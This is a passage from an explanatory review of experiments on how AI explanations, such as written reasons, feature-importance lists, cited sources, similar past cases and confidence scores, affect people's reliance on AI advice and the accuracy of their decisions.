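Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are also written. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with a sentence in the argument. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn a description such as "the number of triangles increases by one in each row" back into shapes, and may find it easier to accept the answer. This is plausible, but the tasks also used different language models, and ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations. The probabilities were less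 useful for the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

### Sources and contradictions

Most questions that people ask a chatbot can't be answered from the text of the question alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied factual questions that few people can answer from memory, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each of 308 US adults answered eight of these questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. It gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

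The last column estimates accuracy if Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved in the same way:

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy with Theta right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 58% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 66% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 65% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 69% |

Explanations led people to follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources led them to follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. When a wrong answer came with sources, adding an explanation raised the share of people who followed the answer from 68.2% to 76.9%, which removed most of the benefit of the sources.

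The last column shows that overreliance is only half of the problem. With a fairly accurate chatbot, an explanation could improve overall accuracy about as much as sources, even though it makes errors harder to catch. Sources alone would give better results than sources with an explanation only if Theta were right less than about 57% of the time. Someone who cares more about rare, serious errors might still prefer sources alone.

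People did not have to open the links, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources and no explanation, 28% of participants clicked on one. If the overall drop of 10 points came entirely from those who clicked, they became about 36 points less likely to follow the wrong answer. That effect would depend on the quality of the sources, which were real and mostly accurate here even when Theta's answer was wrong. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims.

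People also followed wrong answers less often when Theta's explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

This comparison is weaker than the one for sources because the contradictions arose naturally in three questions instead of being added by Kim and colleagues. Those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Worryingly, about 70% of people followed an answer that the chatbot's own figures disproved. Better models probably give fewer contradictory answers, in which case users would lose this warning sign and might not get another.

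The explanations also made people less interested in checking Theta's answers. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71.4% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28.2% if there was one. For wrong answers, the figures were 65.3% and 27.6%.

### Persuasive text

If fluent text makes people agree, more persuasive text might make them agree more. Marusich and colleagues tested this in their experiment on students' grades and adults' incomes, for which GPT-4o wrote neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. No kind of explanation improved accuracy.

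The neutral version increased reliance the most, and was the only one to increase it significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive version had less effect on reliance, perhaps because its exaggerated language seemed manipulative. It also slowed people down. An ordinary, sensible-sounding paragraph therefore seems enough to cause overreliance, and telling a model to avoid salesmanship would not prevent it.

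These explanations were honest attempts to explain a prediction. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than accurate ones did. Someone who wants to mislead users could exploit that, although Marusich's results suggest that the most forceful wording might not be the most effective.

A 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that written explanations slightly improved accuracy. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether sellers were asking a reasonable price. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right 75% of the time, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. People followed 74.6% of the right advice with explanations and 69.9% without, but explanations did not lead them to reject more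 of the wrong advice.

Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on details such as its age and mileage. When the two agreed, people became more likely to follow the AI's overall advice, and the share of errors they caught fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not the assessments agreed. The same model also produced both assessments, so they were hardly independent.

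When the two assessments disagreed, showing them had no effect. This is surprising after the results with Theta, where contradictions made people more sceptical. One difference is that the Brazil figures showed Theta's answer was wrong, whereas a buyer who sees two conflicting assessments of a car still has to work out which one is wrong.

### Explanations that made people reject good ideas

The largest field experiment on written explanations had a worse result. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 evaluators who made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations entered in a social-impact competition held by MIT Solve. Evaluators worked without AI, with an AI recommendation to accept or reject each entry, or with the same recommendation and a written justification.

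Evaluators followed the AI more often when its recommendations came with reasons, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators were most swayed by justifications that were persuasive and consistent across the different criteria.

The 2025 version of the paper reported that both groups with AI did better than evaluators working alone. A later version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. The comparison between the two AI groups is therefore more stable across versions than the comparison with evaluators working alone.

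The written reasons had the strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. Wright reports that evaluators who were given these reasons turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel wanted to advance, and overrode fewer of the AI's mistakes. Wrongly rejecting an idea is harder to notice than funding a bad one, because an organisation rarely learns what a rejected idea would have achieved.

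The study judged evaluators' decisions by the expert panel's verdict rather than by whether the ideas later succeeded, so some of the ideas counted as wrongly rejected might have failed anyway. It shows that written reasons moved people away from the experts' judgement, which was a mistake only if the experts were right.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes from this experiment that withholding the reasons is the cleanest solution when people screen ideas. That seems sensible for a quick first screening in which nobody has time to examine the reasons, but it would be harder to justify for a decision that the applicant has a right to contest.

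### Can the reader check the steps?

Much of this pattern seems to depend on whether readers can check the explanation. They can test an explanation of an LSAT question using only what is on the page. Theta's users could check an answer by opening a source or noticing a contradiction. But nobody can confirm from a paragraph that a particular student will fail, an early-stage idea will succeed or a car is worth its price. In those cases, the paragraph can make the advice sound better without helping the reader test it.

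The comparison of Theta's answers with and without sources is the best evidence for this idea, because the researchers controlled whether the answers included sources. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their participants, tasks and language models. A more convincing experiment would give people the same questions and explanations, and vary only how easily they could check each step.

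The visual puzzles are a partial exception, since everything needed to check those explanations was also on the page. People check an explanation only if doing so is easy enough, which may depend on whether the explanation and the evidence are in the same form. The radiologists are a more serious exception. They could have checked the explanations using the images and their years of experience, but they were no less likely to accept a correct diagnosis when the reasoning for it was faulty.

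People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations, and then chose a final answer. The researchers measured which features of an explanation predicted that the AI was right, and which predicted that players would choose its answer.

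Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were the best signs that the AI was right. Players were more likely to choose explanations that included quotations or resembled the wording of the question. The use of specific evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both whether the AI was right and whether players chose its explanation. Explanations that cited particular clues from the question were also associated with a 12% increase in switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

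This suggests that asking a language model to point to the exact clue, sentence or measurement that supports each step is better than asking it to "explain your answer". But Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random. An AI that can answer correctly may also be more likely to cite the right clue, so asking a weaker system for citations might only make its wrong answers look more trustworthy.

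Changing the layout of an explanation is unlikely to be enough to improve decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 doctors explanations from a conversational AI as a decision tree, flowchart, table or highlighted text. The layout affected how long the doctors took, how hard the task felt and how much they trusted the AI, but not how accurately they diagnosed lung disease. But they were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable AI, so a better layout could not have improved their accuracy much.

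## Why can an accurate feature list fail to improve a decision?

An explanation can describe a model correctly without giving the reader anything that helps judge the case. Jin and colleagues chose the saliency map that best matched their model, and one group of fraud analysts saw exact Shapley values, but neither explanation measurably improved decisions compared with the advice alone. Poor explanation methods therefore can't account for all the disappointing results so far.

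### No new fact about the case

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this claim. The argument goes as follows:

1. A method such as SHAP computes its list from the features of the case and the model's prediction.
2. Imagine an ideal reader who sees the same features and prediction, and who knows how often each combination occurs with each outcome.
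3. The list depends only on things this reader already has, so it can't change their estimate of the outcome.
4. The ideal reader therefore decides equally well with and without the list.

In symbols, let $R(V)$ be the average score of an ideal reader who sees the information $V$:

$$R(V) = \mathbb{E}_{V}\Bigl[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $a$ is the decision, $s$ is the truth (such as whether a borrower will default), and $u(a,s)$ is how well the decision turns out. If $X$ stands for the features, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $Z$ for the explanation, the result is

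$$R(X,\hat{Y},Z) = R(X,\hat{Y})$$

LIME also involves some randomness, but random variation contains no information about the borrower either.

No real person is the ideal reader in the proof, but the proof still narrows down where a benefit can come from. The list has to help people use something they already have or know. Someone checking advice needs to know something that links the listed factors to a likely error. A counsellor who sees "college degree: raises risk" can catch a mistake only if they know, for example, that the model overestimates the risk for graduates.

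The argument depends on the reader being able to see the model's inputs, and sometimes they can't. In the FCA's credit experiment, the lender's message revealed a debt collection account the applicant had never had. This was new information, and a feature list did help people find the error.

Guo and colleagues also show that the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal reader who has all the features. Real people gain a good deal from predictions, but the meta-analyses suggest that explanations add very little to that gain. So the proof alone can't explain why explanations help so much less than predictions. A likely reason is that a prediction combines dozens of details into the one number needed for the decision, which people find hard to do in their heads, while a feature list splits that number back into details.

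*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that information never has negative value for an ideal reader, who could ignore a useless list. When a list makes decisions worse, as it did at the European employment service, the harm must come from how people use it.

### How strong a warning has to be

Even a reader who knows which factors are more common when the AI is wrong may have no reason to reject its advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. "College degree" appears on the feature list in 8 of the 80 right cases (10%) and 6 of the 20 wrong ones (30%), so it is three times as common when the AI is wrong. But the AI is right in 8 of the 14 cases that list a degree, so a reader with no other information should follow its advice every time.

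With two possible answers and equally costly errors, rejecting the advice pays only if the warning sign is common enough among wrong cases:

| AI is right in | How many times as common the sign must be when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% of cases | More than 1.5 |
| 80% of cases | More than 4 |
| 95% of cases | More than 19 |

An accurate AI's feature lists will rarely contain a sign that strong unless the model has an obvious fault. A weaker sign can still change the decision when the reader combines it with something else they know, as may have happened at the Asian microloan company.

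### What real readers might gain

Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which a feature list could help an imperfect reader. Someone who overlooks or misreads features may find a short list easier to use than the whole record. Someone who understands the features but decides carelessly can compare the list with their own idea of what matters and estimate whether the prediction is right. The list can't help in either way if the reader knows nothing about how features, predictions and outcomes are related. That reader needs more direct information, such as the probability that the AI is right.

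Decisions made with AI help often have plenty of room for improvement. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses an experiment on spotting deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal reader could have extracted from all the available information. People's decisions contained about 15% when they worked alone and about 30% when they had the AI's help. They would have done much better by making full use of the prediction, even without an explanation.

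Another common reply is that people have private knowledge. A doctor, for example, can see the patient and the model can't. This knowledge raises the best accuracy that anyone could reach, but an ideal reader who had it would still learn nothing from the feature list. The list helps only if it shows a real reader where to apply what they know.

A feature list might also help people learn over time how a model tends to go wrong. New employees, unlike an ideal reader, don't know this from the start. The experiments so far provide little evidence on whether lists help in this way, because most were short and many, including the one at the European employment service, gave participants no feedback.

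If the information argument explains most of the failures, explanations should help mainly where people miss something useful in the case. Guo and colleagues checked this against two older experiments. In one, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people had missed on their own, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly alone. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so the content of the highlights may have mattered less than the 10-point gain suggests.

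An experiment couldn't refute the proof, but it could cast doubt on whether the proof explains the failures. One such result would be that lists helped complete novices reject wrong advice without also rejecting right advice. Another would be that experts failed to use a list that exposed an error they could easily recognise. The *JAMA* trial comes close to the second result. Clinicians know that pneumonia isn't in the bones, yet heatmaps highlighting bones recovered little of the accuracy they had lost. Perhaps they didn't look closely, or didn't think it worth the effort.

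### When checking costs as much as deciding

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh that effort when deciding how to use an AI's answer. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it is easiest but risks an error. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

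The researchers tested this with 731 people in five studies that used mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was generally right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The table shows differences in overreliance on the scale of the paper's statistical model. Zero means no difference, and a positive number means that people followed less wrong advice with the highlighted path:

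| Highlighted path compared with | Maze | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion only | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Suggestion only | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |

The highlighted path clearly helped in hard mazes, where it also increased accuracy. The result for medium mazes was inconclusive, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help there too. The interval for easy mazes includes an effect as large as the one in hard mazes, so they go too far in counting that result as confirmation that explanations make no difference when a task is easy.

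The most informative comparison is between the highlighted path and written directions. Directions such as "left, up, right, up" gave the same information as the highlighting but took far more work to follow through a maze. They were no better than no explanation. The information argument can explain this difference only if it also counts the effort of using the information.

Three further studies support the same account. When the researchers made mistakes even more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody in the small group of 15 followed wrong advice. People also followed wrong advice less often when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people were willing to give up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

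The mazes show that an easy check can work, but feature lists rarely provide one. A highlighted path is a complete solution, and anyone can test it by looking for walls in the way. A list of six factors behind a risk score offers no comparable test. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

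If effort is the main obstacle to checking, people should catch errors when checking takes almost no effort. Later evidence is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 chatbot study, sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers, but most people still followed answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, even when checking would have taken only seconds, as with the population figures for Brazil. The fraud analysts also don't fit this account. The lists slowed them down, so they seem to have made the effort to read them, but their decisions didn't measurably improve.

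### Can the reader verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning. The paper compares a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but only a moment to check.

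Feature lists usually fail this test for two reasons. A model can be wrong for plausible reasons, as when it predicts default from a low income and missed payments but the borrower repays. It can also reach a correct answer for bad reasons, and a reader who notices them may reject the answer. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to work out the answer from scratch.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification, and by whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone:

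| | Better together than either alone | Better together, but also without explanations | Not better together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

All 18 results for feature importance are in the bottom row. The pattern is striking, but the researchers already knew the studies' results when they classified them, and some of the classifications are debatable. For instance, they put written reasons for logic questions in the bottom row, but ChatGPT-5's reasons for such questions later helped students in Cohen, Kraus and colleagues' experiment. The table's standard is also high, since an explanation can improve decisions without making a person and the AI together better than the AI alone.

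Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything, if it indicates that an error is more or less likely. The warning signs in the earlier example work this way. The loan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu supports this objection. Evaluators overrode the algorithm more effectively when they could see its reasons, even though nothing on the screen could prove that a borrower would repay. Still, an explanation probably helps most reliably when it allows verification.

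Many decisions in public services and finance can't be verified when they are made. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom later defaults. The AI gives the same advice about both, so it is right about one and wrong about the other, but nobody could have used an explanation based on their records to tell them apart. Fok and Weld therefore suggest judging reliance by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, instead of by how each case turned out. By that standard, it can be sensible to follow advice that later proves wrong.

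An explanation that people can't check but that repeatedly helps them catch errors would be strong evidence against their theory. The loan experiments are the best candidates so far. If people could easily check an explanation and it still made no difference, that would show that being able to verify an answer isn't enough. The chatbot's contradictory figures come close to that.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

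People may also take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the AI is reliable. They would then follow its advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI, so blind agreement would have raised accuracy. In the new study, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

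The random highlights on hotel reviews fit this account. The AI was much better than people at spotting fake reviews, so anything that made people agree with it more often, even random highlights, would have improved their accuracy.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the psychological steps. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Of these people, 102 saw SHAP explanations with the AI's advice. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong. They counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, or from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

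Matschak and colleagues report that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Among people with similar trust in the AI and similar views on its responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer such switches. The researchers conclude that explanations have opposing effects, one through scrutiny and one through trust.

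This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they only measured trust and feelings of responsibility, in a survey after the last car. People who had often switched to the AI's answer may have called it competent to justify switching.

The direct comparison between the two groups is also inconclusive. The paper's raw correlations imply that people with explanations made, on average, about 0.3 more switches to wrong answers over the twelve cars (95% confidence interval roughly −0.1 to 0.7). They also made about 0.1 more switches to right answers, but that difference could easily be chance too.

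*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which stood in for non-expert readers. Written versions of SHAP output raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy in tasks about forecasts of a household's electricity use. A placebo test suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content. Because the readers were language models, the study provides little evidence about how people respond.

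The presence of an explanation is not generally the main thing people respond to. If it were, a placebo should work as well as a real explanation. But shuffled factors weakened the benefit for clinicians choosing insulin doses, incorrect explanations changed how people identified birds, and the fraud analysts could tell that something was wrong with the placebo lists. In the *JAMA* trial, heatmaps did not make clinicians more likely to follow a biased model. So the idea that people respond mainly to an explanation's presence fits some online experiments well, but it is a poor general explanation of how professionals respond.

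### Too much to look at

A list can also distract people from the feature that matters. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with several thousand people who used a model to estimate apartment prices. Some saw the model's internal workings, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the internal workings were less likely to correct the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment.

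Transparency should have made those mistakes easier to see. The researchers suspected that people were too busy with the model's numbers to notice what was odd about the apartment, and ran a fourth experiment to test this. Without help in noticing the unusual features, people with the clear model again corrected fewer of its large mistakes. In an unplanned analysis of their first two experiments, the researchers then found that the clear model with eight features had produced the worst results.

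If overload causes the harm, shorter lists should do less of it, and pointing out the unusual feature should remove most of it. The FCA's credit experiment found evidence against this in 2025, when a table with a single row made people less likely to challenge a rejection based on one factor. Matschak and colleagues deliberately limited the number of features, so overload is also an unlikely explanation for any harm in their study. Overload is a good reason to shorten a list of 400 factors, but cutting the list to six won't necessarily make it useful.

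### Different lists for the same prediction

Methods such as LIME and SHAP often produce different feature lists for the same prediction. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026) showed such disagreements to seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care.

The clinicians considered a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger an alarm. For two patients, they saw the top three factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method's top three did not include it. For the other, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

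Most of the clinicians weren't troubled by this. They cared more about whether the alert was accurate, and saw an alert as a reason to examine the patient whatever the list contained. One senior doctor could think of many examples in which different evidence had led to the same conclusion, but also said that information out of context might be enough to "make me less certain".

Their attitude is sensible, but it suggests why such a list may not improve the decision. If a nurse would go to check the same patient after reading either of two quite different lists, neither list has changed what the nurse does next. A list might still affect what the nurse looks for on arrival, but the interviews didn't measure that.

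The study also included only correct predictions. Disagreement between the lists would matter more with a false alarm, where clinicians might spot the error with one list but miss it with the other. What clinicians say in an interview is also only a rough guide to what they would do on a busy ward.

Disagreement between methods probably explains little of the failure to improve individual decisions. If it were a major cause, a more faithful method should produce clearly better decisions, but Jin and colleagues' carefully chosen map made no clear difference, and neither did any of the three methods in the later fraud experiment. Disagreement is still a serious problem for an auditor who needs to know how a model works.

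### Reading a factor as a cause

A correct list can also lead readers to a wrong conclusion if they take it as a description of the world. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in this field generally means an account of how a model works, not how the world works.

Even researchers mistake explanations of a model for findings about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some claimed that a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, and others that one feature was more important than another.

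Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on simulated data whose true effects they had set. SHAP and LIME often got even the direction of an effect wrong, and did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even with simple linear relationships and accurate models.

SHAP shares can mislead because they depend on how far the person is from the average. Suppose each month out of work adds one percentage point to a jobseeker's predicted risk, and the average jobseeker has been out of work for ten months. Someone who has been out of work for four months gets a share of 1 × (4 − 10) = −6 points. The list shows "months out of work: lowers risk by 6 points", although every extra month raises the predicted risk. A jobseeker at exactly ten months gets a share of zero, as if the time made no difference.

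Dividing the share by the distance from the average recovers the true effect here: −6 ÷ (4 − 10) = 1 point per month. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped but didn't solve the problem in general. Even a correct estimate would describe only an association, so helping someone off the unemployment register for a month might not change their prospects.

The misreading is most dangerous when someone uses the list to choose an action, as the child-welfare screeners feared with the what-if tool. But even when the list only accompanies a prediction, a counsellor who reads "college degree: raises risk" as "degrees cause unemployment" may dismiss the factor as absurd and reject the correct prediction. This could have contributed to the harm at the employment service, though Wan and colleagues didn't ask counsellors how they interpreted the list.

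If accurate feature lists fail largely because readers mistake associations for causes, a short note about why a factor is associated with the outcome should help. Readers who understand the method should also do better. But most participants in Weerts and colleagues' 2019 study knew some machine learning, and SHAP still didn't help them spot false alarms. A direct test of the note would be to give counsellors the same lists with and without it and compare how many graduates find work.

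## Which other forms of support have worked, and under what conditions?

A feature list seldom gives a direct sign that the AI is wrong about the current case, but a few past cases might if they show that the AI was wrong about someone similar.

### Two similar cases and how the AI did on them

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while using two kinds of explanation. Half judged whether an American earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then saw them again with an AI's prediction. Eight predictions came with LIME scores, shown as bars or highlighted words. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the right answer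 for each.

The participants were mostly engineers, researchers and doctoral students who knew some machine learning. They had no special expertise in either task. The researchers identified three routes by which they came to override the AI:

- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that some truck drivers are paid well and ignored the AI's prediction.
- They knew something about the features that discredited the prediction. When the AI suggested "teacher", one participant noticed that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did both similar biographies, which belonged to professors.
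- They saw a sign that the AI was unreliable in this case, above all that it had been wrong about both similar cases.

Feature lists seemed to weaken people's own view of the answer, since some participants scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. The lists also gave few signs of unreliability. The table combines the two tasks, using the paper's counts:

| | With feature lists | With similar cases |
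|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 114 of 130 (88%) | 114 of 130 (88%) |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |
| Right alone on the cases the AI got wrong | 31 of 78 (40%) | 38 of 78 (49%) |

The whole difference between the two forms came from cases where the AI was wrong. In 23 of those 78 decisions, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, and participants got 20 of the 23 right. In the other 55, they got 14 right (25%), little better than with feature lists. So the similar cases seem to have helped mainly by showing participants the AI's earlier mistakes.

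In this experiment, two wrong predictions never appeared beside a correct one, so they were an unusually strong warning sign. But more than two-thirds of the wrong cases did not have them. People had also got 15 of the 23 cases right on their own, so these cases were somewhat easier.

People did worse on these cases with a prediction and a feature list than with no AI. The study had no prediction-only arm, so it can't show whether feature lists made overreliance worse than the AI's prediction alone would have.

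Chen and colleagues also report that people shown similar cases were right about 71% of the time, more often than they were unaided and more often than the AI (62.5%). However, the researchers had deliberately included extra AI errors. The two models were normally right about 81% and 75% of the time. If people had behaved the same way at those rates, they would have been right about 81% and 76% of the time, which is no real improvement on the AI alone.

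### Similar cases without the AI's record

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes a larger randomised experiment from 2024, which did include a group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation. Its 274 participants were crowdworkers, psychology students and other people recruited at a university. They identified birds in 12 photographs, then saw advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. Each of the other groups also saw one of three explanations: SHAP highlights on the photograph, the two most similar photographs from the training data, or those two photographs with SHAP highlights added.

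| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Feature highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

No form of explanation did better than the advice alone. Combining the two forms did no better than showing only similar photographs, and the researchers suspect the combination gave people too much to look at.

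Similar cases didn't help here, possibly because this study, unlike the 2023 one, didn't show the species in each similar photograph or the AI's prediction for it. The researchers left these out because feature highlights contain no equivalent information. People could therefore see which photographs the AI treated as similar but not whether it had identified them correctly, and a bird that looks similar can make a wrong answer more convincing.

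In 2021, Wang and Yin also found no advantage for examples over feature lists, and they used only examples that the model had classified correctly. The three experiments differed in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. A direct test would show all participants the same set of similar cases, but tell only half of them whether the AI got each case right.

In the second part of the bird experiment, participants had to guess the AI's answer from the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people who saw two similar photographs of the species it had named guessed correctly 34 percentage points more often than people who saw feature highlights. But being able to guess the AI's wrong answer did not make people better at rejecting it.

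The evidence on showing clinicians examples is mixed. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. As with other results in their review, part of that gain may have come from the AI's advice itself. In Prinster and colleagues' study, when the advice was right, doctors did worse with a typical X-ray than with a box on the patient's own image. In public services, showing staff similar cases can also lead them to repeat colleagues' mistakes, as the child-welfare screeners feared.

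### Counterfactual images and counterfactual loans

A counterfactual image is a copy of a scan that software has altered just enough to change the model's output. Comparing it with the original can show what the model responded to.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2022 study that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back to the parts of the image that influenced it. People who saw counterfactual images understood the model better, trusted it more and were more satisfied with the explanation.

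None of these gains shows that people made better diagnoses. The participants were not medical experts, so they had little knowledge to help them notice when the AI was wrong. The study also had no comparison group that saw only the AI's predictions.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) measured the decisions of 288 online volunteers, most with little experience of lending, who each judged eight loan applications. Some had no AI, and others saw a prediction with its confidence and the model's overall accuracy. The remaining groups also saw similar cases, a feature list, a rule or a counterfactual explanation.

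The main analysis found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups. The coefficients from an exploratory analysis imply that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Designers would want this effect, but it comes from one of many unplanned comparisons and needs to be replicated.

These volunteers found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature lists, the opposite of the result with images. This may be because people can easily compare an altered scan with the original, but have to work harder to interpret a list of changes to a loan application.

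### The AI's record on cases like this one

Some forms of support indicate how far to trust an AI without explaining its reasoning. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when they were given the AI's record on past cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, although they did not report understanding the system any better. Giving them the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

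The record might help a doctor decide when to rely on the AI. Suppose an AI is right for 90% of all patients but only 55% of those over 80, and a doctor working alone is right for 70% of both groups. Based on the overall figure alone, the doctor would always follow the AI, but with the record for older patients, the doctor would know to be wary of its advice about them. A feature list would not normally contain that information.

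This fits the 2023 finding that people usually rejected wrong advice when they saw that the AI had failed on both similar cases. But a record can mislead if it covers only a few cases. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer out of ten cases right. Someone also has to decide which past cases count as similar.

The article is aimed at physicians, but its abstract describes the 272 people only as "participants", so the result may not hold for doctors.

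A more common approach is to show how confident the AI is in each prediction. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, while information about performance made no significant difference. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that people followed confident predictions more often without becoming more accurate.

Confidence can also cause overreliance. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, high confidence more than tripled the odds that people would follow the AI, and they tended to follow confident advice even when it was wrong. A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. ChatGPT-5's probabilities in the law school test were not calibrated, since they were often close to 100% for wrong answers.

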